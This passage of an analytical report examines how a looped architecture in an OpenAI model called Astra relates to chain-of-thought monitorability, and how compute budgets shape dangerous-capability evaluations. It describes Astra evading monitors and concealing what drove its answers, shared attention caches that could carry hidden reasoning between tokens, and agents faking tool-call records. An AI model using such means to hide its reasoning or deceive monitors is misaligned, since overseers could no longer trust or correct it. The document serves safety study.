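| Depth of a single pass relative to GPT-4 | Share of layers that repeat | Most loops within twice GPT-4's depth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 2 |
| 1.0 | 60% | 2 |
| 1.0 | 20% | 6 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 4 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 6 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 16 |

Estimates of two to four loops therefore assume that most of the stack repeats. Astra could loop a small block many more times and still be consistent with Pachocki's statement.

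OpenAI does not appear to have published the calculation behind the factor of two. It has also kept GPT-4's design secret, so outsiders can't convert the factor into a number of layers or steps. Redwood Research suggested stating depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, which would have avoided this problem. Pachocki also did not say whether he was counting layers or smaller operations, or whether the count covered one token or a whole response.

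Taken literally, "within a factor of two" means between half and twice GPT-4's depth. Astra could therefore be up to four times as deep as another recent OpenAI model, and the statement would still be true. The statement also applies only to the models OpenAI had in September, not to later ones such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November.

Twice GPT-4's depth is modest by one standard, since an unlooped successor that followed the usual growth trend would have been about that deep by the time Astra was released. Redwood estimated that ordinary growth in training compute makes models about 1.22 times as deep each year. Astra was released three and a half years after GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, and 1.22 to the power 3.5 is almost exactly 2. However, Redwood based its trend on open models, and OpenAI's may not have followed it. If GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, was much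 shallower than the trend predicts, Astra could be much deeper than Sol and still fit the trend from GPT-4.

### What the system card reports about monitoring

OpenAI released its monitoring results with the model. Its *Safety overview* (2026) lists the decline in monitorability among the most important facts about the launch. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the phrase "a substantial decrease" from the system card.

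OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the detailed results, comparing Astra with Sol on OpenAI's suite of monitorability tests. Sol was also the monitor, at a reasoning effort between high and extra high. OpenAI tested the monitor with access to only the chain of thought, only actions and final outputs, and everything the model produced. To exclude unreliable results, OpenAI required at least three real cases in tests of what a model did. In tests that changed the input, the change had to have a detectable effect in at least 10% of cases.

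The monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning when it had access only to the chain of thought, although the gap narrowed for longer chains. It also did significantly worse on Astra when it had access to everything, but better when it had only actions and outputs.

Astra's shorter chains of thought explain most of the decline. They often left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed, and more of Astra's chains were empty or nearly empty. The difference was largest at medium effort, where Astra wrote much less than Sol. In three of the test environments, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length.

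In two environments, one on destructive actions and one on health questions that include a patient's opinion, Astra remained harder to monitor even when its reasoning was longer. Information that researchers had added to the prompt changed its answers, but in its reasoning Astra justified them on what looked like independent grounds. A higher token limit would probably restore some of the lost monitorability but would not fix this problem.

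OpenAI also examined the tests in which Astra did better. On two of them, Astra's final answers mentioned the added information more often, which was a real improvement. Other gains came from mistakes by the monitor. On one test, the difference came mostly from two cases the monitor had missed for Sol.

Astra also has much more control over its chain of thought than earlier models. OpenAI ran the question-answering part of the suite it introduced in March. It compared chains of similar length because short ones are easier to control. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction about its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. The result was similar across three sets of questions and eight types of instruction.

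This reverses part of what OpenAI found in March, when frontier models had little control over their reasoning and reinforcement learning reduced it further. Tomek Korbak, who worked on the problem at OpenAI, said that control increased during Astra's reinforcement learning and that, across several generations of models, control was strongly correlated with how well they performed without a chain of thought. A developer that relied on the March result would have expected more reinforcement learning to make it harder for a model to manipulate its chain of thought.

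OpenAI then instructed Astra to avoid detection. Astra was better than Sol at evading monitors that had access only to the chain of thought. Monitors that also had access to its actions caught nearly all sabotage attempts in most tests, but OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that deliberately did badly on a test. Most of these results depend on OpenAI's instructions, so they measure what Astra can do more than what it tends to do.

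One experiment shows that Astra still depends on written reasoning. OpenAI gave it maths problems that took 1,000 to 32,000 output tokens to solve, and told it to work on them secretly while doing another task. A monitor with access to everything detected the reasoning every time. If Astra could do that much work between tokens, it would not have needed to write its reasoning down.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested Astra before its release. It found that Astra followed instructions about its chain of thought in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. Astra's reasoning was more compressed than that of earlier models and contained more phrases with unclear meaning, though the testers could generally follow it. AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitors and made no claim about its overall monitorability.

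AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability broadly, to include actions, outputs and any other evidence. Under this definition, a developer that can monitor less through the chain of thought can partly compensate by monitoring the model's actions, but investigators of an incident such as the Hugging Face attack would still have less evidence of the model's reasons.

### Astra without a chain of thought

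The system card also includes AISI's measurement of how well Astra solves maths competition problems without written reasoning. Astra's 50% time horizon was 30.9 minutes, about 8.6 times Sol's 3.6 minutes, or 3.1 doublings. Ward and colleagues estimated one doubling every 373 days, and at that rate this increase would take more than three years. Their trend did not reach 25 minutes until 2030.

The comparison with the trend is rough because Ward and colleagues used a wide mix of subjects, while AISI used only maths. AISI also warned that Astra's score may be too high because its training data may have included the problems or their solutions (contamination). A model can recall an answer without reasoning, so contamination could make it look much better at hidden reasoning than it is.

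An outside tester avoided most of this risk by generating new problems at random. Each problem was a program that performed a long list of operations on four variables, such as subtracting one from another, and the model had to give one variable's final value. The tester checked that Astra used no reasoning tokens. The horizon here was the program length at which a model answered correctly half the time. Astra's horizon was about four times as long as that of Sol, the next best OpenAI model, and seven times as long as GPT-4's.

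The tester then found that Astra could sometimes predict the result of a long, simple program without carrying out every step. Two new versions of the test used operations that leave fewer shortcuts. One only swapped values, and the other used addition, subtraction and a logical operation on binary digits. All the models did worse on these versions, but Astra still led by about a factor of three. Its advantage therefore seems real, though smaller than the first version suggested.

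### Does twice the depth explain the result?

Ward and colleagues found that a doubling of the time horizon went with about 1.3 times as many layers. If this relationship held for Astra, the horizon would grow with depth as follows:

horizon relative to GPT-4 = 2^(log d / log 1.3)

Here d is the model's depth relative to GPT-4. If d is 2, the horizon doubles 2.64 times, which makes it about 6.2 times as long. This is close to the factor of seven that the outside tester measured, but the match is not enough to conclude that Astra is twice as deep as GPT-4 or that its depth explains its ability.

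The match is weak evidence because Pachocki gave a range, and the prediction varies widely within it. A model 1.5 times as deep as GPT-4 would have a horizon only 2.9 times as long, and one of equal depth would have the same horizon.

The prediction is just as sensitive to the figure of 1.3. If doubling the horizon required 1.2 times the layers, twice the depth would give 14 times the horizon. If it required 1.5 times the layers, twice the depth would give 3.3 times the horizon. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, whose author worked on the horizon study, says the team was not very confident in the precise number. The figure also reflects differences in size and training, and a loop may add less than distinct layers would.

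The two measurements also use different units, since the formula predicts human working time on varied questions and the outside tester counted steps in a calculation. If each step needs a fixed number of layers, doubling the depth only doubles the number of steps the model can do, unless it finds shortcuts. By this reasoning, depth explains at most a factor of two of the sevenfold improvement, and the rest must come from using each layer more efficiently.

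With the 1.3 figure, Astra would have to be about 1.5 times as deep as Sol to account for a threefold lead, 1.7 times as deep for a fourfold lead, and 2.3 times as deep for AISI's result. All three ratios are consistent with Pachocki's statement, and OpenAI has not published Sol's depth either. If OpenAI published the ratio of Astra's depth to Sol's, that would be more useful here than the comparison with GPT-4.

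### Whether looping is just another way to add layers

Defenders of the design argue that only the amount a model can compute between tokens matters for monitoring. A model with 32 layers looped twice has the same depth as an unlooped model with 64 layers, and nobody treated it as a crisis when developers built models with more layers. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* suggests the looped version might be slightly easier to monitor, because the second pass has to reuse the same weights and so can compute fewer things.

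Raschka adds that a shorter chain of thought may be a sign of ability, because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes that it has to go back and correct. For example, the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna writes about 80% more tokens than Sol for similar performance, and nobody seems to think this makes Sol dangerously opaque. Astra writes less than Sol for the same accuracy. If Raschka is right, Astra's reasoning would have been shorter even without looping.

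Good evidence supports part of this argument. Shorter chains account for most of the decline in monitorability, and larger models had less readable reasoning before anyone suspected OpenAI of looping. But ability and looping could both contribute. When Ladhak and colleagues ran Koi-4B with more loops, its scores rose and it wrote up to a third fewer tokens. Someone who saw only the scores and token counts might have attributed the whole change to ability.

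Fewer mistakes also can't explain why Astra was harder to monitor in some environments at equal length, or why its reasoning left out relevant evidence. Reasoning with no mistakes still needs to show what the answer depends on.

Critics accept that depth matters, but they don't think a factor of two is small enough to be reassuring. If the 1.3 figure is even roughly right, doubling the depth gives two or three doublings of what a model can do without writing. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who consulted experts on circuit complexity, thinks a bound on depth has to be very low to be much use.

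How serious this is depends on which ability is dangerous. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites a rough estimate by Joey Yudelson that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its success at evading monitors on a test called SHADE-Arena. By this estimate, a factor of two would make only a small difference. Yudelson's estimate also relies on the no-CoT horizons, so it has the same weaknesses as the 1.3 figure.

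### Whether shared attention states undo the limit

Astra's loops might share cache entries, as Koi-4B's can. If they do, hidden reasoning could continue from one token to the next, and a limit on loops per token would no longer limit the model's depth.

This can't happen if every loop has its own entries, because the second loop reads only second-loop entries. The longest hidden path is then as long as in an unlooped model with that many layers, and Korbak and colleagues' argument that long reasoning has to pass through the text still holds.

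Even partial sharing lets information pass from later loops back to earlier ones. Huginn, for example, can run with fewer cache slots than loops. If it runs ten loops with five slots, the sixth loop overwrites the first loop's slot, the seventh overwrites the second's, and so on. When the model begins the first loop for the next token, it reads the values that the sixth loop stored for the previous token, so the result of five loops reaches the first loop without becoming text.

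The model can add five more loops at the next token and pass the result on again. When the loop count is a multiple of the number of slots, the path grows by

extra loops per token = loop count − cache slots

After 1,000 tokens, the longest hidden path runs through about 5,000 loops, even though the model runs at most ten per token. With ten cache slots, the path gains no extra loops and the ordinary limit holds. Geiping and colleagues say that sharing the cache makes the computation deeper than the number of loops. The first part of the objection is therefore correct, because a loop limit does not bound depth if the loops share cache entries.

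It is less clear that a model would learn to reason along this path. In ordinary training, each loop runs on all the tokens of a text at once before the next loop begins. When the first loop runs, the sixth loop's entries don't yet exist for any token, so the model gets no practice using them. Reinforcement learning on text that the model generated with a shared cache might reward this kind of reasoning by chance, but nobody has shown that it does.

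Sharing has also tended to make models worse. Raschka reports that Nanbeige's developers halved the cache by sharing it between the two passes, but the model did worse, so they released the version with separate entries. Koi-4B also lost a little accuracy on most tests. If the longer path had let these models do much more reasoning, they should have improved on at least the problems that need many steps. Both models are small, though, and a model trained specifically to use the path might do better.

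Raschka also describes a design that deliberately creates such a path. The full-bandwidth transformer of August 2026 mixes the last vector for one token into the input for the next. With this design, a one-billion-parameter base model wrote shorter reasoning on a set of maths problems without losing accuracy. Its reasoning returned to the usual length after the researchers trained it to follow instructions. This suggests that a hidden path between tokens can replace some written reasoning, but ordinary later training can undo the effect.

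OpenAI has not said whether Astra's loops share cache entries. Whether Pachocki's statement rules out sharing depends on what he meant by depth. If he meant the longest path between readable tokens, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues define it, his statement can be true only if the loops don't share entries, because sharing would have taken Astra far beyond twice GPT-4's depth. If he meant layer runs per token, his statement could be true with or without sharing.

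Outside tests can't settle the question. Astra did unusually well on the outside tester's programs, which would suit a model that carries results forward in a shared cache because each operation follows the last in the text. But better training could produce the same lead. OpenAI could answer the objection with a one-sentence description of the cache, or by running the same test on a version of Astra with separate cache entries for every loop.

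### Whether the design invites more loops

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research asked whether Astra's design made it much more natural to increase depth in later models, because a developer can deepen a looped model without storing more layers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that even if OpenAI went no further, others might.

Published models give some reasons for doubt. Loop counts have mostly fallen since Huginn, and Loopie, a 20-billion-parameter model from July 2026, uses two loops. Nanbeige's developers found that loops beyond the second brought small gains, slowed training and made it less stable.

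Two loops can still be worthwhile. Raschka describes SMELT, a September 2026 study that ran the middle half of a model's layers twice. For a fair comparison, the researchers made the looped model narrower and gave it more experts, so that it had about the same compute per token, number of parameters and cache size as an unlooped one. They estimated that looping reached the same loss with 6.8% to 18% less training compute. This is much less than the 50% to 90% that Kahn mentions, but a company that spends heavily on training would still want the saving.

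None of this rules out higher loop counts in frontier models. Prairie and colleagues found that the best number of loops rose with the compute budget, and no one has published a comparison near Astra's scale. OpenAI has said it won't accept a decline in monitoring beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned. It did not quantify that limit, so outsiders can't tell how many more loops the limit would allow.

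### OpenAI's study of the causes

On 10 November, OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a study of why reasoning becomes harder to monitor, with Pachocki among the authors. It examines pre-training, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data. It uses two indirect measures, which are how capable a model is without a chain of thought and how well it can control its chain of thought.

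According to the summary, lower perplexity and "some architectural changes" improve reasoning without a chain of thought, while reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase control. Perplexity, like the loss in the scaling laws for looped models, measures how badly a model predicts text. The researchers call both measures imperfect but conclude that models will become harder to monitor as developers scale them up.

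The summary does not specify how much of the change came from architecture, or connect the architectural changes it mentions to Astra, so it is hard to reconcile fully with OpenAI's September statements. Pachocki had written that monitoring was getting worse for reasons that did not depend on architecture, and Korbak said OpenAI believed the drop in Astra's monitorability came from a jump in intelligence. The summary and these statements could both be right if looping contributed only slightly in Astra. The Russian business magazine Инк reported that the study covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and linked the decline partly to architecture, but it also gave no figure for architecture's share.

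Pre-training is a plausible alternative to depth as an explanation for Astra's results. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the perplexity figures OpenAI released for its models changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. They began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and were much lower by GPT-6.2. Lower perplexity means better prediction of text, and if that improves reasoning without a chain of thought, some of Astra's lead would have appeared in an unlooped model. However, OpenAI used only a small amount of text for the measurement, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact.

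Perplexity is also difficult to separate from architecture. According to the scaling law that Schwethelm and colleagues fitted, a second loop lowers a model's loss. If OpenAI looped Astra's layers, some of the improvement in perplexity may come from looping. Crediting everything associated with perplexity to pre-training would then understate the effect of depth.

A developer could separate the two by training a looped and an unlooped model on the same data to the same perplexity and comparing what they can do without written reasoning. It could then apply the same reinforcement learning to both and compare their monitorability. OpenAI has trained families of models for earlier monitoring studies, so it could probably run this experiment at a small scale.

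Other research shows that monitorability can change a lot while depth stays the same. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes experiments on three models, each made harder to monitor by a different kind of training. Bakker, Anwar and their colleagues trained the models to write reasoning that was more informative about their outputs, without using a monitor in the reward, and monitorability improved in all three.

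Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the November system card, reports that OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Outsiders don't know either model's depth, so they can't say whether looping contributed to the difference.

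## Testing for dangerous capabilities at different compute budgets

Developers and government institutes test frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, and use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. Every test of an agent has a compute cap, because the agent might otherwise never stop. If a model breaks into a test system within 2 million tokens, it has that ability at any larger budget too. If it fails, the evaluator learns only that 2 million tokens were not enough, and someone who pays for 50 million may succeed with the same model. A low cap can therefore make a model look safer than it is, but not more dangerous.

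### How AISI's cyber results depend on the budget

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests that the institute had run alongside Irregular, a company that evaluates the security risks of AI models. Each used some of its own private cyber tasks and models released in or before November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns (agent steps). AISI's software compacted the record of earlier work to fit the model's context window.

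Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Success grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. For example, AISI says a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points for each of the 4.6 doublings. Older models also gained from larger budgets, but less than newer ones.

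AISI's *More compute, more capability* offers an explanation for the steady rise, which is that longer tasks need more tokens. AISI took 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, and compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed for each with the time a skilled person would take. The relationship was roughly

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^a, with a between 0.7 and 1.0

If a one-hour task takes at least 2 million tokens, a 20-hour task would take between 16 and 40 million. This is consistent with results from The Last Ones, a simulated attack that is one of AISI's hardest tests and would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A low cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the most important for safety.

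AISI also gives a rule of thumb that a one-minute task takes an agent thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a week of work billions. These figures rise faster than the fitted exponent implies. Even if a is 1, a task that lasts a full week needs about 10,000 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, which comes to 100 million at most. An evaluator setting a cap for week-long tasks shouldn't rely on either estimate for a week without trial runs.

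A larger budget also lengthens the estimated time horizon. In its cyber tests, AISI uses an 80% horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For one recent model, this rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million. At the frontier, it rose from about two hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because the longest task in AISI's suite takes 12 hours. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reported that AISI had kept its usual cap of 2.5 million tokens for comparability, and that without a cap, success rates were too high for it to calculate horizons.

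The token budget also affects how fast models seem to improve. With 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI had estimated that cyber horizons doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If horizons appeared to double every four months at the lower budget, they would appear to double every two and a half months at the higher one. Evaluators using different budgets could therefore disagree about how much time there is to prepare safeguards, even if they test the same models competently.

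### Results in mathematics, software and medicine

Cyber tasks might be unusual, because an agent can try an attack, see that it failed and try again. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) therefore tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks in other subjects. The models ranged from Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. Each model made ten attempts at each task, five with feedback after each answer on whether it was right and five without. It could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but the software stopped an attempt when three answers in a row meant the same thing.

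The table compares the typical budgets in published tests with the largest budgets in the study. Where typical budgets vary, the table uses the highest. The last column divides the gain by the increase in budget, measured on a logarithmic scale, to make the benchmarks comparable.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Points gained | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
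| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that larger budgets barely improve scores on TerminalBench or SWE-Bench Pro. The small gain on TerminalBench mostly reflects the narrow range of budgets tested, since the largest was only 37% above the typical one and all six models were still improving when they reached it. On SWE-Bench Pro, scores hardly changed when the budget nearly doubled, which is better evidence that the typical budget is enough. The FrontierMath result is the least certain because it rests on only 12 problems, and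 the gain has a margin of error of 11 points either way.

The scoring is generous because an attempt counts as a success if any of its answers is right, even if the model never learns which one. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer in attempts without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each was right and 9.3 when it wasn't. Whether an attacker could benefit from many answers depends on how easy the answers are to check. A hacker soon finds out whether a break-in worked, but someone following bad advice on making a weapon may not find the error until much later.

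The study also kept a cap of 16,000 reasoning tokens each time the software called the model, however large the budget for the whole attempt. A model that needed one long stretch of reasoning might have reached this cap with millions of tokens left in its budget.

### Comparing generations at matched budgets

McFadyen and colleagues argue that evaluators should compare old and new models under the same rules and over the same wide range of budgets. If a new model is tested with a larger budget than its predecessor, evaluators can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the model and how much from the budget. Testing both with a small budget avoids this problem but can hide much of the progress, because newer models often gain more from additional tokens.

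The researchers separated the progress into reach, reliability and efficiency. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate attempts, reliability is how often it succeeds on those tasks, and efficiency is how few tokens it needs. They added AISI's cyber tasks to the five other benchmarks. Newer models had greater reach on all six and were more reliable on five, but they used significantly fewer tokens on only four. Progress came mainly from solving harder tasks and solving them more often, and an evaluator who sets a low cap can miss both. However, according to AISI, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

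Giving two models the same number of tokens doesn't always give them the same amount of compute, because looping a model's layers adds compute to each token. If GPT-6 Astra loops its layers and GPT-5.6 Sol does not, a test that gives both 50 million tokens may give Astra considerably more compute. An evaluator who doesn't know the loop count can also compare the models at equal cost, although token prices include the developer's profit as well as its computing costs.

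### Running a test at several budgets

These studies suggest a way to test for any dangerous ability. The evaluator tests the model at a range of compute budgets, plots success against compute and looks for a plateau. The range should extend to the highest budget allowed in deployment, and the evaluator can estimate success beyond it.

The lowest budget should represent a casual user and the highest a well-funded attacker. If the highest budget is too low, the test won't reveal the ability. The time a person would need for the task gives a first estimate of the tokens required, as it did for The Last Ones. The evaluator also has to raise or remove limits on turns and time, which can end an attempt long before the tokens run out.

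An evaluator can use one set of runs to test several budgets. McFadyen and colleagues ran each attempt to the largest budget and recorded the number of tokens at which it first succeeded. An attempt that succeeded after 6 million tokens counts as a failure at 5 million and a success at 10 million. This saves a lot of money, but it assumes that the model would have worked the same way under the smaller budget. A model that is shown its remaining budget, as with Anthropic's task budgets, might work differently.

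Evaluators should record why each failed attempt ended, because a model that ran out of tokens might have succeeded with more. Among the failures in which models received feedback, 39% on TerminalBench ended because the tokens ran out, compared with 14% on FrontierMath and 1% on SWE-Bench Pro. Scoring all of these failures as inability would be a mistake, particularly on TerminalBench. Most of the others ended because the model kept giving the same answer, which is better evidence of inability, though a different prompt or set of tools might have helped.

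To decide whether a curve has reached a plateau, McFadyen and colleagues measure its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

slope = (score at the largest budget − score at half that budget) / log₁₀ 2

They call the remaining growth weak if the slope is less than one percentage point per tenfold increase. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, the last doubling must add less than 0.3 points, which is hard to measure with a small test. FrontierMath's 12 problems gave 60 attempts per model with feedback, so a single late success adds 1.7 points and rules out a plateau. Even with no late successes and 60 independent attempts, the true chance of a late success could still be as high as about 5% per attempt.

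Scores can stop rising with more compute for opposite reasons. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving at a low score, probably because it could do no more, while Claude Mythos Preview stopped at a high one. Even when extending a single attempt no longer helps, dividing the compute among separate attempts can. On HealthBench, dividing the largest budget among ten attempts raised the share of tasks with at least one success from 50% to 78%. The benefit was smaller for newer models, and some of them did slightly worse with separate attempts on FrontierMath. An evaluator should test both a single long attempt and several separate ones before concluding that a model has reached its limit.

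Testing costs rise quickly at the largest token budgets. With its cap of 50 million tokens, AISI paid an average of about $10 per attempt, and always less than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of the 71 cyber tasks in the study by McFadyen and colleagues would cost about $3,550 per model. In MirrorCode, a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs, one model used up to a billion tokens. If costs grew in proportion, running the cyber tasks with that budget would cost about $71,000 per model.

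Irregular suggests calculating the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. As the budget per attempt grows, this figure falls when the first successes appear, then rises as more money goes to attempts the model can't complete. AISI recommends finding the lowest point to avoid overspending, but in a safety test that point can be misleading. Suppose 20 of 100 attempts succeed with a budget of $4 per attempt, and 30 of 100 succeed with $10. The cost per success rises from $20 to about $33, but the larger budget reveals an ability that the smaller one misses, and an attacker may be willing to pay about $13 more per success.

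An evaluator who can't test at the highest budget, or whose success curve is still rising at that budget, has to extrapolate. The simplest method is to extend the straight line that AISI found when it plotted success against the logarithm of the budget. At 5.4 points per doubling, a model that succeeds 30% of the time with 50 million tokens would reach about 41% with 200 million. The true figure may be lower. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), which tested four agent systems on four benchmarks, found that solutions kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but the curves bent below a straight line at the largest budgets. Better tools or prompts could push the result higher.

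The evaluator should therefore report a range and explain how it was calculated. One check is to fit the curve using only results up to 10 million tokens, predict the score at 50 million and compare the prediction with the real result. The error gives some idea of how far to trust the next extrapolation. AISI is developing methods to forecast results at large budgets from smaller runs, as well as "minimum informative budgets", which would be large enough to show that a model's capabilities have stopped improving with more compute.

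### Better models and larger budgets

A higher score can come from a better model, a larger compute budget or both, for example when an evaluator tests two generations of a model on the same hacking tasks.

| Model | Success with 2 million tokens | Success with 32 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 10% | 18% |
| New | 20% | 44% |

If the old model had 2 million tokens in last year's report and the new one had 32 million in this year's, the success rate would appear to have risen by 34 percentage points. Changing only the model would raise it by 10 points, and changing only the budget would raise it by 8. The other 16 points appear only when both change, because each doubling of the budget adds 6 points for the new model and 2 for the old one. Those 16 points therefore can't be correctly assigned to one cause. If stronger safeguards were required at a 40% success rate, neither change alone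 would trigger them.

A large enough budget can make up for a weaker model. At 2 points per doubling, the old model would need 64 million tokens to match what the new one does with 2 million. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a real model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much compute at inference to reach the same performance. This ratio varies between tasks, and larger models gain more from each token on long, difficult ones.

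Comparing models at a fixed budget shows more clearly how much the model itself contributes. *EdgeBench* (2026) gave successive models two hours on the same 18 tasks and measured how much their performance improved during that time. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, improved about eight times as much as GPT-5-Codex, released in September 2025. However, the budget was fixed in hours, so a faster model could have used more tokens.

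Budgets can also grow without any decision by the developer. If the price of tokens halves, a user of the new model in the example gains 6 points for the same money. A safety test that set its highest budget in dollars would then be out of date, even though the model had not changed.

Some measures capture only the model's contribution. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes a proposal to base shared capability thresholds on perplexity and other evaluations. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity does not measure gains from step-by-step reasoning. In the example, the old and new models would probably have different perplexities, but neither would change if the budget rose from 2 million to 32 million tokens. The other evaluations would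 have to measure the budget's effect.

### What company frameworks require

In a 2026 talk at ICML, a machine learning conference, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown criticised how companies deal with this problem. Brown argues in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* that single scores hide trends that matter for safety. He proposes plotting performance against compute and updating companies' safety frameworks to account for realistic use of large budgets. Slides from a Stanford course (2026) make the criticism more bluntly, noting that a safety evaluation usually costs less than $100, while a state could easily spend $10 million. The difference is a factor of 100,000, or about 17 doublings, which is far too large to extrapolate across.

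The criticism is only partly fair to OpenAI, Brown's employer. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires evaluations to approximate the full capability that the attackers OpenAI considers could get out of a model. Testers must use a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the most capable settings and the best available supporting software. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

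But the framework's rules for measuring capabilities don't set a budget in tokens or dollars, or require a curve showing results at different budgets. Even if a model is set to reason as hard as possible at each step, the number of steps it can take is still left open. One evaluator could stop at 2 million tokens and another at 50 million, and both could claim to have followed the rules. The framework's thresholds don't specify a cost either. For example, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, whether this costs $100 or $10 million.

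The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the framework when it designated Astra as the company's first Critical model in cybersecurity. It described what Astra could do "with the right tools and access", which leaves out the cost. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes new safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and then to release. These reviews consider whether the protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. They could also consider the budget, since a customer's spending limit is a form of access.

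OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers legal duties such as those in the EU's AI Act, does use compute thresholds. The Act's threshold counts the compute used in training, so a customer can't push a model over it by giving the model more tokens. OpenAI's rules are not evidence for or against Brown's criticism of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks.

A low compute budget matters most when a test finds no dangerous capability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats Sol and two smaller models, Terra and Luna, as High risk in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but finds that none of them reaches the High threshold for AI self-improvement. Testing with more tokens could not overturn the High ratings, but it might overturn the self-improvement finding. AI research also consists largely of long tasks, which a low cap cuts off first. A curve of success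 against compute would therefore be most useful for self-improvement.

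## Publishing a limit, checking it and raising it

A safety test covers a model only at the budgets the evaluator tried, so it can become outdated if the developer later raises a limit. Ryan Greenblatt raised the same worry after Pachocki stated that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He replied that Astra might still have a "dial" that OpenAI had set low and could easily turn up.

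### Whether OpenAI could turn up Astra's depth

Greenblatt's questions appear in full in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* He asked about depth in later training runs, and whether OpenAI could readily deploy Astra itself with much greater depth and correspondingly better performance, perhaps after a little fine-tuning (further training). He would be much less concerned if Astra ran only a few loops and running more brought little benefit.

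OpenAI does not appear to have answered him. Whether an operator can change the loop count after training probably depends on whether OpenAI varied it during training. In the discussion below the analysis, its author points out that Huginn rarely ran 64 loops in training but could use them afterwards. A developer could do most of the training at a low count to save compute, then raise it near the end. In an ordinary model, extra layers slow down all of training, and the operator can't simply add more later.

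The Hugging Face attack suggests why a higher limit could be dangerous. OpenAI's agents faked tool calls, the records of what they had asked their software to do. Greenblatt thinks that agents capable of long hidden reasoning could have used faked calls to build an elaborate false account of their actions. The analysis's guess is that twice GPT-4's depth is too little to devise a robust strategy for this, but that 10 or 20 times might be enough. If one pass through Astra were as deep as GPT-4 and the whole stack repeated, going from two loops to ten would bring it into that range. It would also take five times as much compute per token, which makes it somewhat less likely that anyone would raise the limit casually.

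### What holds a limit in place

Training can make extra loops useless, but it can't prevent an operator from running them. To test whether a model's weights limit its depth, an assessor could run it at its normal loop count, then at two and four times that count, on problems it has to solve without written reasoning. The assessor would then repeat the test after some fine-tuning. If scores rose with the loop count, the weights would not be enforcing the limit, but if they didn't rise, better fine-tuning might still make the extra loops useful. Anyone can run this test on an open model, but for a closed one the assessor needs permission to change the loop count and train the model.

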